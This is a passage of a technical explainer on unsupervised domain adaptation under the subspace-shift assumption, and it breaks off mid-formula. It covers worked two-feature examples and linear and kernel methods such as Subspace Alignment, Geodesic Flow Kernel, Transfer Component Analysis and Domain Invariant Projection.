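# Subspace shift and invariant feature learning: when a shared representation makes the remaining shift harmless

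## What the subspace assumption says and what follows from it

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the text of an email, and returns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". Training fits the function to labelled examples. The standard guarantees about new examples hold only if those examples come from the same probability distribution as the training examples, and in practice they often don't. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) collects cases from medicine, astronomy, speech recognition and several other fields. Medical scanners, for instance, differ in vendor, calibration and acquisition protocol, so a diagnosis system trained on one centre's scans often does badly on another's.

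In this literature, a *domain* is a probability distribution over pairs of an input x and a label y. The *source domain* supplies the labelled training data, and the classifier has to work on the *target domain*. Both domains have the same kinds of input and the same set of labels, but differ in how often each pair occurs. *Unsupervised domain adaptation* means training with labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The setting is common because target inputs are usually easy to collect, while labelling them takes people, time and money.

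Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues describe an everyday case in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, a spam filter that learns from the email of a group of earlier users and then has to work for a new one. The earlier users' email, labeled as spam or not spam, is the source domain. The target domain is the new user's email, which has no labels.

### How two domains can differ

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, as P(x) · P(y | x) and as P(y) · P(x | y). Two standard types of shift each keep a different conditional factor fixed.

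Under *covariate shift*, P(x) differs between the domains while P(y | x) stays the same. The new user gets more invoices and fewer newsletters than the earlier users did, but they would all label any given message the same way. Under *label shift*, also called target shift or prior shift, the class proportions P(y) differ while P(x | y) stays the same. Half of the new user's mail is spam, compared with a fifth of the earlier users' mail, but messages within each class look the same as before. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a medical example in which the training data come from a case-control study with equal numbers of healthy and infected people, and the test data come from the general population.

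*Conditional shift* is the harder case, in which P(x | y) or P(y | x) itself differs. One user marks a gym's weekly offers as spam and another wants to read them. (Some authors speak of "concept shift" and reserve the term for a change in P(y | x) while P(x) stays put. Conditional shift, as used here, carries no such restriction.)

Covariate shift and label shift can both be corrected by reweighting the source examples. For covariate shift, each example gets the weight Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x), where s and t stand for source and target, so inputs that are more common in the target than in the source count for more in training. For label shift, the weight is Pₜ(y) / Pₛ(y). Reweighting is sound if the conditional factor is the same in both domains and the source data cover everything that occurs in the target. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) calls covariate and label shift arguably the most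 popular assumptions in the field, but reports the criticism that they are not enough for common adaptation tasks.

Conditional shift is impossible to handle without target labels unless we assume some further structure, because the labels in the target could otherwise be anything. The subspace assumption is one such structure.

### The assumption

Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024), in *SKADA-Bench*, a benchmark of adaptation methods, state it as follows. The two domains differ in P(x) and in P(x | y). Yet there is a function φ, which turns an input x into features φ(x), such that

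Pₛ(φ(x)) = Pₜ(φ(x))  and  Pₛ(y | φ(x)) = Pₜ(y | φ(x)).

The function φ is the *representation*. It can be a linear projection (hence the word "subspace") or a function that a neural network has learned. The left-hand equality is *feature matching*, which means that the features have the same distribution in both domains. The right-hand equality concerns the *label relation*, the probability of each label given the features. A difference between domains that disappears under a suitable φ is a *subspace shift*. If φ is a linear projection, all of the difference then lies in the directions that the projection discards.

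For the spam filter, suppose the earlier users all work at one firm, where mail from outside addresses is mostly spam, and the new user is a freelancer whose clients all write from outside, so an outside address is weaker evidence of spam. If the distribution of message wording and the probability of spam given the wording are the same for the earlier users and the new one, then a φ that keeps the wording and drops the address satisfies the assumption.

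Ben-David and colleagues define the label relation at a feature value z as the average of P(y | x) over all the inputs that φ maps to z, weighted by how often a domain produces each input. The relation therefore depends on the domain. Two domains can agree on the label of every input and still disagree on P(y | φ(x)), because they mix different inputs into the same feature value. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) point out in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that agreement on inputs carries over to features in general only when φ is invertible, that is, when it loses no information.

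Pan, Tsang and colleagues (2011) gave an early statement of the assumption, with "approximately equal" in place of "equal", in *Domain Adaptation via Transfer Component Analysis*. Most adaptation methods of the time assumed covariate shift. Pan and colleagues objected that in many real problems P(y | x) changes too, because of noisy or changing factors behind the data. They offered the existence of φ as a weaker assumption, but neither assumption implies the other. The subspace assumption can hold where covariate shift fails, as the example below shows, but it is violated by a covariate shift that also changes the share of each class.

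SKADA-Bench includes a simulated dataset with this kind of shift. The source data lie in a plane, where one class is a large round cloud of points and the other is a set of smaller clouds along its sides. Flipping the source data along the diagonal gives the target data, and the two domains coincide when projected onto the diagonal. *Subspace method example on subspace shift dataset*, a demonstration by Bueno, Collas and Kachaiev in the accompanying software library, compares classifiers trained with and without a projection. A classifier trained on the raw source data gets 6.25% of the target points right, far worse than guessing. One trained on a one-dimensional projection from transfer component analysis, the method of Pan and colleagues, gets 80%. Another subspace method in the same script gets 1.25%, so a method can miss a shared projection even when the data were built to have one.

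### A worked example with two features

As a smaller example, suppose the label y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the input consists of two binary features, a and b. Feature a equals y with probability 0.9 in both domains. Feature b equals y with probability 0.95 in the source and 0.05 in the target. The two features are independent given y.

The choice between a and b matters only when they disagree. In the source data, b is right and a is wrong with probability 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, while a is right and b is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Since b is right in about two-thirds of disagreements, a good learner with plenty of source data will output b, which is the best source classifier. It errs on 5% of source cases and 95% of target cases.

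Reweighting does not help, because the covariate-shift assumption is false here. The features agree in 86% of source cases and only 14% of target cases, so the covariate-shift weights make the disagreements count for much more. But within the disagreements, the source labels still match b two times out of three, so the reweighted classifier still outputs b.

Now let φ(x) = a. Feature a is a fair coin in both domains, so feature matching holds. It equals the label with probability 0.9 in both, so the label relation is also the same. A classifier that outputs a errs on 10% of cases in both domains. Its error is five percentage points higher in the source and eighty-five lower in the target.

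The classifier that uses a is not the best possible one for the target, though. Because b is wrong on 95% of target cases, a classifier that outputs the opposite of b errs on only 5% of them, and anyone with target labels would find it quickly. The shared feature a is the better choice only for someone who has to use one classifier in both domains, or who can't find out whether b tends to match the label or its opposite. For that person, 10% is the lowest possible average error across the two domains, because in an equal mixture of them b matches the label exactly half the time, whatever a is, and so adds no information.

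The example belongs to a family that *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) calls two-bit environments. These are an abstract version of Colored-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in red or green ink, where the colour usually agrees with the label in training and usually disagrees with it in testing. In one of the paper's cases, the digit gives the wrong label 25% of the time in every domain, while the colour gives the wrong label 10% of the time in one training domain and 20% in the other. Ordinary training on both domains produces a classifier that follows the colour. In a test domain where the colour is wrong 90% of the time, this classifier is also wrong 90% of the time, whereas a predictor that used only the digit would still be wrong 25% of the time.

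### Why the error is equal in both domains

The 10% in both domains is no accident of the numbers. Let g be any classifier that uses only φ(x). Then

Pₛ(φ(x), y) = Pₛ(φ(x)) · Pₛ(y | φ(x)) = Pₜ(φ(x)) · Pₜ(y | φ(x)) = Pₜ(φ(x), y),

errorₛ(g) = Pₛ(g(φ(x)) ≠ y) = Pₜ(g(φ(x)) ≠ y) = errorₜ(g).

Multiplying the two halves of the assumption gives the top line, so features and labels have the same joint distribution in both domains. The line below it follows because whether g makes a mistake depends only on φ(x) and y. The same argument works for any other loss that compares the prediction with the label.

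The result must cover every g, as it does, because nobody knows in advance which classifier the training will produce. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They learn φ from unlabelled data of both domains, freeze it, and then fit a predictor to the source labels. Under the two equalities in their lemma, the best predictor on the features is the same function in both domains, so a predictor that is nearly optimal for the source is nearly optimal for the target. "Optimal" here means best among predictors that use φ(x), which excludes the classifier that reverses b once φ has discarded b. Their setting already includes covariate shift on the raw inputs, but the equal label relation is still a separate condition in the lemma.

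If the assumption holds, a labelled test set held back from the source domain also measures the target error, so evaluating the classifier doesn't require target labels.

Real data satisfy such equalities only approximately, if at all, but an approximate version of the argument still holds. The source and target errors of any classifier on φ(x) differ by at most the total variation distance between the two joint distributions of φ(x) and y, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities in the two domains. For example, if this distance is at most 0.03, the two errors differ by at most three percentage points.

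### Equal error can be high error

The two equalities support only the claim that a classifier trained on the subspace performs equally well in both domains, not that it "will perform well across both domains", as Lalou and colleagues write. The extreme case is a constant φ, which sends every input to the same value. Kouw and Loog give the example of multiplying every feature by 0. The output has the same distribution in both domains, so feature matching holds perfectly. In the two-feature example, the shift is then harmless, but every classifier built on this output is useless because it errs on 50% of cases in each domain.

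Less extreme versions occur in ordinary data. Pan and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which one direction separates the classes but differs somewhat between domains, while the other is low-variance noise. A procedure based only on matching distributions selects the noise direction.

Ben-David and colleagues measured the effect on text. The task was to tag each word with its part of speech, with labelled sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* as the source and biomedical abstracts as the target. To measure how far apart the domains were, they trained a *domain classifier*, a model that tries to tell source features from target features, and converted its error into a distance from 0 (it can only guess) to 2 (it is always right). On the original three million binary features, the distance was 1.796, and a tagger trained on the source mislabelled 25.3% of target words. A random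 projection down to 200 dimensions reduced the distance to 0.223 but raised the target error to 56.1%. The projection had removed information indiscriminately, including information the tagger needed, so the training loss on the source also rose, from 0.003 to 0.254. Another 200-dimensional projection, built from the way words co-occur with words frequent in both domains, had nearly the same distance, 0.211, but a target error of 21.6%, so the distance was almost no help in choosing between the two projections.

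Source labels help here because we can measure the source error of a classifier on φ(x) and rule out φ if the error is high. Methods that look for a shared representation therefore also require φ to keep useful information, either by preserving the variance of the data or by fitting the source labels directly.

### The class proportions have to be equal

The assumption also has an implication for P(y), which does not appear in it. Averaging the label relation over the features gives the share of each class:

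P(y) = Σ P(y | φ(x) = z) · P(φ(x) = z), summed over all feature values z.

(For continuous features the sum becomes an integral.) Both factors on the right are equal in the two domains, so Pₛ(y) = Pₜ(y). If a fifth of the earlier users' mail is spam and half of the new user's is, no φ can satisfy both halves of the assumption, and a method that forces the features to match must lose accuracy. Kouw and Loog describe work with a weaker requirement. It looks for features whose distribution within each class, P(φ(x) | y), is equal in the two domains, so the class proportions can differ.

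If φ is constant, the label relation is just P(y). The constant map therefore satisfies both halves of the assumption whenever the class proportions are equal in the source and target, and no map satisfies both when they are unequal. So assuming only that some φ exists amounts to assuming equal class proportions, which is a weak assumption. It becomes much stronger with the unstated requirement that φ keep enough information to predict the label well. For example, if a classifier on the shared representation has 10% error in the source, it must also have 10% error in the target.

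### Only feature matching can be checked

Unlabelled data from both domains are enough to test whether φ(x) has the same distribution in each, but not whether the label relation is the same, because Pₜ(y | φ(x)) involves target labels, which unsupervised adaptation lacks. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fit φ to make the label relations agree, so they look for a φ that matches the feature distributions and preserves the data's properties, and "then assume" that the label relations match too. Kouw and Loog argue more generally that assumptions about conditional distributions cannot be verified in practice, and that every adaptive classifier fails on some problem.

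Feature matching at least makes it possible to compare the label relation between domains. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that comparing P(y | x) between domains has no definite answer when some inputs occur in only one of them. The conditional probability at an input that never occurs is arbitrary, so the measured difference can take any value. To avoid this, they pair each source point with nearby target points and compare labels across the pairs. Once the features match, each region of feature space has the same probability in both domains, so the comparison has a definite answer, though finding it requires target labels.

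In the two-feature example, b alone is a fair coin in both the source and the target, so it passes the observable check just as well as a does. A domain classifier given only b can do no better than guess. The table lists the four obvious choices of φ, with the errors of the best classifier that can be learned from source data alone.

| Features kept | Features match? | Label relation equal? | Source error | Target error |
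|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | no | no | 5% | 95% |
| a | yes | yes | 10% | 10% |
| b | yes | no | 5% | 95% |
| none (constant φ) | yes | yes | 50% | 50% |

Someone without target labels sees the "Features match?" column and the source errors. From these, b looks like the best choice in the table because its features match perfectly and its source error is half that of a.

The drop in agreement between a and b from 86% to 14% shows that something has changed between the domains, but not which feature now usually disagrees with the label. Suppose that in a different target b still equals y with probability 0.95, while a matches y only 10% of the time. The features would again agree in 14% of cases and each would again be a fair coin, so the unlabelled data would have exactly the same distribution. In that target, though, the classifier on b errs on 5% of cases and the classifier on a on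 90%. Preferring a therefore requires knowledge that is not in the data, for example that the shape of a digit determines its label and the colour of the ink does not.

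## Linear and kernel methods that look for a shared subspace

Most of the methods that researchers built on the subspace assumption between about 2009 and 2016 do not use such knowledge. They use linear algebra to make unlabelled source and target data similar, and assume that the relation between the data and the labels then matches too. Some compute a separate subspace for each domain and then relate the two. Others search for a single projection that makes the distributions match, which is closer to the assumption as stated.

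### One subspace per domain: Subspace Alignment

Fernando, Habrard and colleagues (2013), in *Unsupervised Visual Domain Adaptation Using Subspace Alignment*, introduced Subspace Alignment, a method that takes only a few lines of code. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a dataset varies most. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. With each input x written as a row of D numbers, the method goes as follows.

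1. Standardise the features to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Compute the first d principal components of the source data and, separately, of the target data. Put them in the columns of two D × d matrices, Cₛ and Cₜ.
3. Compute the d × d matrix M = CₛᵀCₜ.
4. Give each source input the coordinates xCₛM and each target input the coordinates xCₜ.
5. Train a classifier on the mapped source data with their labels, and apply it to the mapped target data.

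The matrix M = CₛᵀCₜ minimises ‖CₛM − Cₜ‖², the sum of squared differences between the entries of CₛM and Cₜ. Because the columns of Cₛ are perpendicular and have length 1, CₛM exactly reproduces the part of Cₜ that lies inside the source subspace, and no choice of M can reproduce the rest. If the two domains have the same components, M is the identity matrix and both domains get the same projection.

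The number of components d is the only parameter. Fernando, Habrard and colleagues (2014), in *Subspace Alignment For Domain Adaptation*, an extended version of the earlier paper, prove a bound on how far the mapping computed from a sample can differ from the mapping for the full distribution. The bound gets worse as the gap between the d-th eigenvalue and the next one shrinks, because directions with nearly equal variance are hard to tell apart in a finite sample. They use the bound to set a largest safe d, then pick the d up to that limit with the lowest cross-validation error on the labelled source data. The method doesn't otherwise use source labels until it trains the classifier.

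The method maps source inputs with xCₛM and target inputs with xCₜ, whereas the subspace assumption has a single φ. Fernando and colleagues chose separate subspaces because, they argue, projecting everything onto a common subspace uses only the features that both domains share, while separate subspaces can also use a feature specific to one domain if it correlates with shared ones. The proof of equal error still works with two functions, provided that the mapped features and the labels have the same joint distribution in both domains. But the method does not optimise for this condition directly. It moves basis vectors closer together, which may or may not bring the feature distributions closer, and it assumes that the two domains label inputs in roughly the same way.

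### Subspace Alignment in two dimensions

Suppose the data lie in a plane and d = 1. Each domain then has one principal direction, a unit vector, and M is a single number, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Let the source have two equally large clusters, with positive examples at distance 2 from the origin along its principal direction and negative examples at distance 2 in the opposite direction.

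If the target data are the source data rotated by 60 degrees, M = 0.5. Multiplying by M moves the source clusters from 2 and −2 to 1 and −1, while the target clusters are at 2 and −2 on their own axis. A threshold at 0 still classifies everything correctly, but the "aligned" distributions no longer match, although they matched perfectly before the multiplication. The source data shrink because the best approximation to a vector by a multiple of another is its projection onto that other vector, which is shorter than the original when the two point in different directions.

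At 90 degrees M = 0. All the source data collapse to a single point, and no classifier can learn anything from them.

When the rotation exceeds 90 degrees, the method swaps the classes. Suppose the target data are rotated by 120 degrees. A principal direction is a line with no preferred end, so the target's line makes an angle of 60 degrees with the source's, and the method aligns the nearer ends. This puts the positive source cluster on the same side as the negative target cluster, and the classifier gets every target point wrong. A rotation of 60 degrees in the opposite direction would have produced the same unlabelled data with the classes swapped, so no method could tell the two cases apart without further assumptions.

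With more components, the same happens along each pair of directions. The singular values of M are the cosines of the *principal angles* between the two subspaces, which measure how far apart the subspaces are.

In the two-feature example from the previous section, the angle is 90 degrees. With each feature coded as −1 or 1, the source data vary most along the diagonal on which a and b rise together, because the two usually agree. In the target they usually disagree, so the data vary most along the other diagonal. The diagonals are perpendicular, so M = 0, even though a alone satisfies the whole subspace assumption. Keeping both components doesn't help, because CₛCₛᵀ is then the identity matrix. The source coordinates xCₛCₛᵀCₜ reduce to xCₜ, and the method only rotates both domains in the same way. A classifier whose predictions don't depend on the choice of axes is still wrong on 95% of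 target cases.

### Following the path between the subspaces

An earlier approach, by Gopalan and colleagues, treats the change from source to target as gradual. If the source shows cars from the front and the target shows them from the side, subspaces between the two might describe cars at intermediate angles. Their method samples several subspaces along the shortest path (the *geodesic*) from the source subspace to the target subspace, projects the data onto each one, and concatenates the results into one long vector.

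In 2012, Gong, Shi and colleagues, in *Geodesic Flow Kernel for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, replaced the sample with the whole path. Let Φ(t) be the basis of the subspace at time t, with the source subspace at t = 0 and the target subspace at t = 1. For two inputs written as columns, the similarity is

k(x, x′) = ∫₀¹ (Φ(t)ᵀx)ᵀ(Φ(t)ᵀx′) dt = xᵀGx′.

The integral has a closed form, so computing k requires only the D × D matrix G, which depends on the two subspaces and the principal angles between them. A *kernel* is a function like k that returns the inner product of two feature vectors without computing the vectors themselves. Many standard classifiers can work from a kernel alone.

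Take one component in the plane again, with an angle θ (in radians) between the principal directions. The path turns the source direction steadily into the target direction. G gives a weight of ½(1 + sin θ / θ) to the direction midway between them and ½(1 − sin θ / θ) to the direction perpendicular to that. At 60 degrees the weights are about 0.91 and 0.09. At 90 degrees they are about 0.82 and 0.18, so the data no longer collapse, but two paths are now equally short, one turning each way. In the two-feature example, the midpoint of one path is the direction of a, the feature we want, and the midpoint of the other is the direction of b. We cannot tell from the unlabelled data which path to use.

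The Geodesic Flow Kernel doesn't minimise an objective, so there is no trivial solution to guard against. It applies the same linear map to both domains, as the subspace assumption requires, but it doesn't make the features match. In the plane, G is invertible whenever θ is above zero, and an invertible map cannot make two different distributions identical. The kernel gives less weight to the directions in which the subspaces differ, and discards only the directions perpendicular to both subspaces.

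Gong and colleagues choose the subspace dimension d without labels. They compute a third PCA subspace from the pooled data and measure its angles to the source and target subspaces. A larger d preserves more variance, but eventually the subspaces contain perpendicular directions, and what the classifier learns along one of those doesn't transfer. They therefore choose the smallest d at which this happens. They also rank possible source domains, using a related score that combines the principal angles with differences between the distributions along them. When the target was photos from a digital SLR camera, webcam photos ranked above Amazon product photos, in line with the measured accuracies.

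Their tests used photographs of ten kinds of object from four collections, with a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. The kernel beat the original features on all eight source–target pairs in the main comparison. Accuracy rose from 53.1% to 74.9% on the pair of SLR and webcam photos, which are much alike, and from 20.8% to 36.9% on a pair of collections taken mostly from the web.

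### Matching variances as well

Sun and Saenko (2015), in *Subspace Distribution Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that data from the two domains can still be spread differently after the subspaces are aligned. Standardising the inputs, as in step 1 above, is not enough to prevent this. It gives every original feature a variance of 1, but the variances along the PCA axes still depend on how the features correlate in each domain.

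To fix this, they add a matrix A, so that the source coordinates become xCₛMA. Here A = Eₛ^(−1/2)Eₜ^(1/2), where Eₛ and Eₜ are the diagonal matrices of source and target eigenvalues. The first factor scales each component to a variance of 1, and the second gives it the target's variance. If A is the identity matrix, the method reduces to Subspace Alignment. A second version applies the same correction to the Geodesic Flow Kernel. In Sun and Saenko's tests on object photographs, which used subspaces of 10 to 100 dimensions, both versions consistently beat the methods they extend.

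The variances match exactly if M is the identity matrix, but generally not otherwise. In the 60-degree example, the two eigenvalues are equal, so A = 1 and the source clusters stay at 1 and −1. In the two-feature example with both components kept, A is again the identity matrix, because the two domains have the same eigenvalues in the same order, only along different diagonals. The correction then does nothing, even though the only visible shift is the difference in covariance. The later method CORAL avoids this by matching the feature covariance matrices directly, without subspaces.

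Feature distributions can differ even when their means and covariances match exactly, so the method may align them only partly. Like the two methods before it, it also doesn't ensure that the relation between features and labels is the same across domains.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Searching for one projection that works for both domains requires a measure of how different two sets of projected data are. The usual choice is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). Its definition starts from a set of functions F:

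MMD = sup over f in F of ( Eₛ[f(x)] − Eₜ[f(x)] ).

In words, it is the largest difference between the source average and the target average that any function in F can produce. If F is too rich, some function will separate any two finite samples, so F has to be limited. The standard choice is the functions of norm at most 1 in the space that belongs to a kernel k. Let ψ be the feature map of that kernel, so that k(x, x′) is the inner product of ψ(x) and ψ(x′). For n source inputs xᵢ and m target inputs zⱼ, the estimate is then

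MMD² = ‖ (1/n) Σ ψ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ ψ(zⱼ) ‖²
= (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xᵢ′) + (1/m²) Σ k(zⱼ, zⱼ′) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ).

The first line is the squared distance between the average kernel features of the two domains. The second writes this distance using only kernel values, as the average similarity within the source plus the average similarity within the target, minus twice the average similarity across domains.

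The kernel determines which differences between distributions MMD can detect. Suppose a feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability in the source and always 0 in the target. The linear kernel k(x, x′) = xx′ compares only means, which are both 0, so the MMD is 0. The kernel (1 + xx′)² also compares the means of x², which are 1 and 0, and gives MMD² = 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. Under a *universal* kernel, such as the Gaussian, the MMD of two distributions is zero only if they are identical (reviewed in Baktashmotlagh, Harandi and Salzmann, 2016, *Distribution-Matching Embedding for Visual Domain Adaptation*).

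### Transfer Component Analysis

Pan and colleagues first published Transfer Component Analysis in 2009, two years before the longer paper that states the subspace assumption. The method begins with the kernel matrix K, which holds the similarity of every pair among all N = n + m source and target inputs. Each new feature is a weighted sum of an input's similarities to these N inputs. The weights for d features form an N × d matrix W, which solves

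minimise tr(WᵀKLKW) + μ tr(WᵀW), subject to WᵀKHKW = I.

The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The matrix L has entries 1/n² for pairs of source inputs, 1/m² for pairs of target inputs and −1/(nm) for mixed pairs. With these entries, the first term is the squared distance between the source and target means of the new features. H subtracts the overall mean, so the constraint fixes the spread of each feature over the pooled data and makes the features uncorrelated. This rules out W = 0, which would send every input to the same point.

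Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero turns the problem into an eigenvalue problem. The columns of W are the d leading eigenvectors of

(KLK + μI)⁻¹KHK.

For a single feature, this means maximising the variance of the pooled data divided by the sum of the squared gap between the domain means and a penalty on large weights. Solving the eigenvalue problem takes time proportional to dN², whereas an earlier method by the same group had to solve a semidefinite program, which took time that grew with roughly the 6.5th power of N. Features for new inputs are also easy to compute, since they depend only on the new inputs' similarities to the old ones.

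Pan and colleagues add the μ term to limit the complexity of W and keep the matrix invertible. The term also favors directions with high variance. The constraint alone does not, because any direction with some variance can meet it if the weights are large enough. A direction with little variance needs large weights, which the μ term penalizes. If μ were zero, every direction without a gap between the means would be equally good, including the low-variance noise direction in their earlier example.

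### Why the direction of greatest variance need not be the stable one

PCA is a much simpler way to preserve variance, but it doesn't distinguish variance within domains from variance between them. Suppose one coordinate has variance 9 in each domain, with domain means 8 apart, and another has variance 4 in each domain and the same mean in both. In a pooled sample with equal numbers from each domain, the gap adds 8²/4 = 16 to the variance of the first coordinate, for a total of 25. PCA on the pooled data therefore picks the first coordinate, even though most of its variance comes from the shift. Transfer Component Analysis with a small μ gives this coordinate a ratio of at most 25/64 and ranks the other much higher, because its means don't differ.

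Running PCA separately on each domain removes the gap between domains from the calculation but doesn't solve the problem, because the first coordinate is still the one with the greatest variance. In photographs, it might be the brightness of the scene, which varies a lot within every domain, differs between an online shop and an office, and is of little use for telling whether the picture shows a mug.

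Pan and colleagues built a two-dimensional dataset of this kind. A nearest-neighbour classifier got 50% of target points right on the raw data, 48% on the first principal component and 82% on one transfer component. On their dataset with the noise direction, accuracy was 60% with an older method that only looks for matching distributions, 82% on the raw data and 86% with Transfer Component Analysis. The domains were farther apart along the transfer component than along the direction the older method chose, so accepting some mismatch improved accuracy.

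### Matching distributions after the projection

Transfer Component Analysis keeps only d combinations of the kernel features, and its MMD compares only the averages of those combinations. It can therefore miss differences between the domains even with a universal kernel, for which equal averages of all the features would imply equal distributions. With a linear kernel, it compares only means. In the two-feature example, a and b have the same means in both domains and are uncorrelated in the pooled data, so every direction in the plane gets the same score.

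Baktashmotlagh and colleagues make this criticism and reverse the order of the steps. Their method, first described in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Domain Invariant Projection* (Baktashmotlagh, Harandi and colleagues, 2013), projects the data and then applies the kernel. It looks for a D × d matrix W that minimises the MMD between the projected source and target inputs, subject to WᵀW = I. With a Gaussian kernel, this compares the full distributions inside the subspace, so it is a direct attempt at feature matching.

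This problem is harder to solve because W now appears inside the kernel, so no eigenvalue formula gives the answer. Baktashmotlagh and colleagues use a gradient-based search over the space of d-dimensional subspaces, which can end in a local minimum.

The constraint WᵀW = I stops the projection from shrinking the data to a point, but the method can still choose a noise direction that has the same distribution in both domains. Pan and colleagues replaced the variance constraint in their own method with this one and tested the result on locating mobile devices from WiFi signal strength. It did worse than the full method, which they attributed to the loss of important information.

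In the two-feature example with d = 1, Domain Invariant Projection rules out more directions than any of the methods above. The MMD under a Gaussian kernel is zero for a alone and for b alone. It is positive for any other direction, because the distribution of the projected value depends on how often a and b agree. This leaves two candidates, one of which is right, but feature matching cannot determine which.

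Baktashmotlagh and colleagues trained on Amazon object photographs and tested on webcam ones. They reported 46.7% accuracy for their method, compared with 42.0% for Subspace Alignment, 40.1% for Transfer Component Analysis, 38.9% for the Geodesic Flow Kernel and 37.2% without adaptation. On three of the six pairs with Amazon or Caltech images as the source, the Geodesic Flow Kernel did worse than no adaptation. The baseline was a support vector machine, which is harder to beat than the nearest-neighbour rule used in the 2012 tests. All these figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best result over seven settings of the classifier's regularisation, and picking the best setting requires target labels.

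*Joint cross-domain classification and subspace learning for unsupervised adaptation* (Fernando, Tommasi and Tuytelaars, 2014) summarises Transfer Subspace Learning as a method that starts from an existing subspace method, such as PCA, and adds a penalty for the distance between the projected distributions. The distance is a Bregman divergence, a family that includes squared differences between densities. The original criterion guards against trivial solutions, because a projection that discards all the variance scores badly on the PCA part however well the domains match. The weight on the penalty controls the trade-off between keeping variance and matching the domains.

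Transfer Joint Matching, from 2014, keeps the objective and constraint of Transfer Component Analysis but changes the penalty on the weights. Each row of W belongs to one source or target input. The method penalises the sum of the lengths of the source rows, which pushes entire rows to zero, so source inputs that don't resemble the target can drop out of the representation. This combines a subspace with a form of reweighting. Both methods match features, and neither checks the label relation in the target.

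### What source labels can add

*Scatter Component Analysis* (2015) lists four goals for a shared representation: separate points with different labels, keep points with the same label together, spread out the data as a whole, and reduce the mismatch between domains. Transfer Component Analysis covers the last two. The first two require labels, which are available for the source, and most of the methods have a version that uses them.

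| Method | What it fits | What rules out a trivial solution | How source labels can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace Alignment | the two bases | PCA fixes both subspaces first | a learned distance before PCA, or a class-separation term for M |
| Geodesic Flow Kernel | nothing (closed form) | PCA fixes both subspaces first | partial least squares instead of PCA on the source |
| Subspace Distribution Alignment | the two bases, then variances | PCA fixes both subspaces first | no labelled version in the original paper |
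| Transfer Component Analysis | means of the new features | fixed variance for each feature | a term for dependence on the labels |
| Domain Invariant Projection | full distributions after projection | perpendicular directions of length 1 | a penalty on the spread within each class |
| Transfer Subspace Learning | a subspace criterion plus a divergence | the subspace criterion | linear discriminant analysis instead of PCA |
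| Transfer Joint Matching | means, with few source inputs | fixed variance for each feature | only through the classifier |

Partial least squares, in the second row, looks for directions that vary together with the labels. Gong and colleagues found that using it for the source subspace raised accuracy on all eight pairs, for example from 74.9% to 79.1% between the SLR and webcam photos. They suggest that PCA sometimes keeps directions that contain little information about the classes.

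Fernando, Tommasi and Tuytelaars go further and learn the representation and the classifier together. With the target basis Cₜ fixed, they choose a source basis V and classifier weights w to minimise

‖w‖² + α‖V − Cₜ‖² + β · (classification loss on the source data).

A large α pulls the source basis towards the target's, and a large β puts more emphasis on getting the source labels right.

But source labels only show how features relate to labels in the source, so using them can help or hurt. Pan and colleagues show this by comparing an unlabelled version of their method with a labelled one, which rewards statistical dependence between the features and the source labels. In one synthetic dataset, the same direction separates the classes in both domains. The labelled version classified 79% of target points correctly. The unlabelled version got 56%, which is negative transfer because the raw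 data gave 69%. In another dataset, the separating direction differs between the domains, and the labelled version got 68% while the unlabelled one got 90%.

The two-feature example belongs with the second dataset, because the source labels favour b.

### Coupled subspaces: assuming one good predictor

*Domain Adaptation with Coupled Subspaces* (Blitzer, Foster and Kakade, 2011) starts from the label relation instead. Its main example is predicting the star rating of a product review from its text. Reviews of kitchen appliances contain phrases such as "a breeze" that never occur in reviews of books. Reweighting can't help with such phrases because the source data don't contain them.

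They make two assumptions:

1. A single linear predictor is right for both domains: E[y | x] = β · x, with the same β in the source and the target.
2. Each domain has a projection that loses nothing relevant: E[y | x] is also a linear function of Πₛx in the source and of Πₜx in the target. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate Πₛ and Πₜ.

The first assumption is a strong form of covariate shift. It holds the relation between features and labels fixed, so the feature distributions don't have to match. The second assumption makes it possible to learn about phrases that occur only in the target. To estimate the projections, Blitzer and colleagues split the features into two halves and look for directions in which the halves correlate. Phrases that tend to occur together then end up in the same direction.

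Suppose that Πₜ keeps only one direction, in which "works well" and "don't buy" have weights of equal size and opposite sign, positive for "works well". "Don't buy" also occurs in book reviews, where the labels show that it lowers the rating by two stars. Since the target predictor can use only this direction, it must treat "works well" as raising the rating by two stars, although no labelled review contains that phrase.

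The theorem on perfect transfer generalises this. It concerns the shared directions, which are those in which both domains vary. If projecting them with Πₜ gives every direction that Πₜ produces from target data, then any predictor of the coupled form that is optimal on the source is also optimal on the target. This is because optimal source predictions determine the correct weights on the shared directions, the same weights are correct on the target by the first assumption, and the projection leaves no other weights to determine. The condition fails for a group of kitchen phrases that occur only with one another, because nothing links them to a phrase with a known weight.

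A second theorem covers finite samples. Choose coordinates in which the projected target data have variance 1 in every direction, and let λᵢ be the variance of the projected training inputs along the i-th eigenvector of their covariance matrix. If the labels have a variance of at most 1 given x, the expected squared error on the target exceeds the best possible by at most

(1/n) Σ 1/λᵢ,

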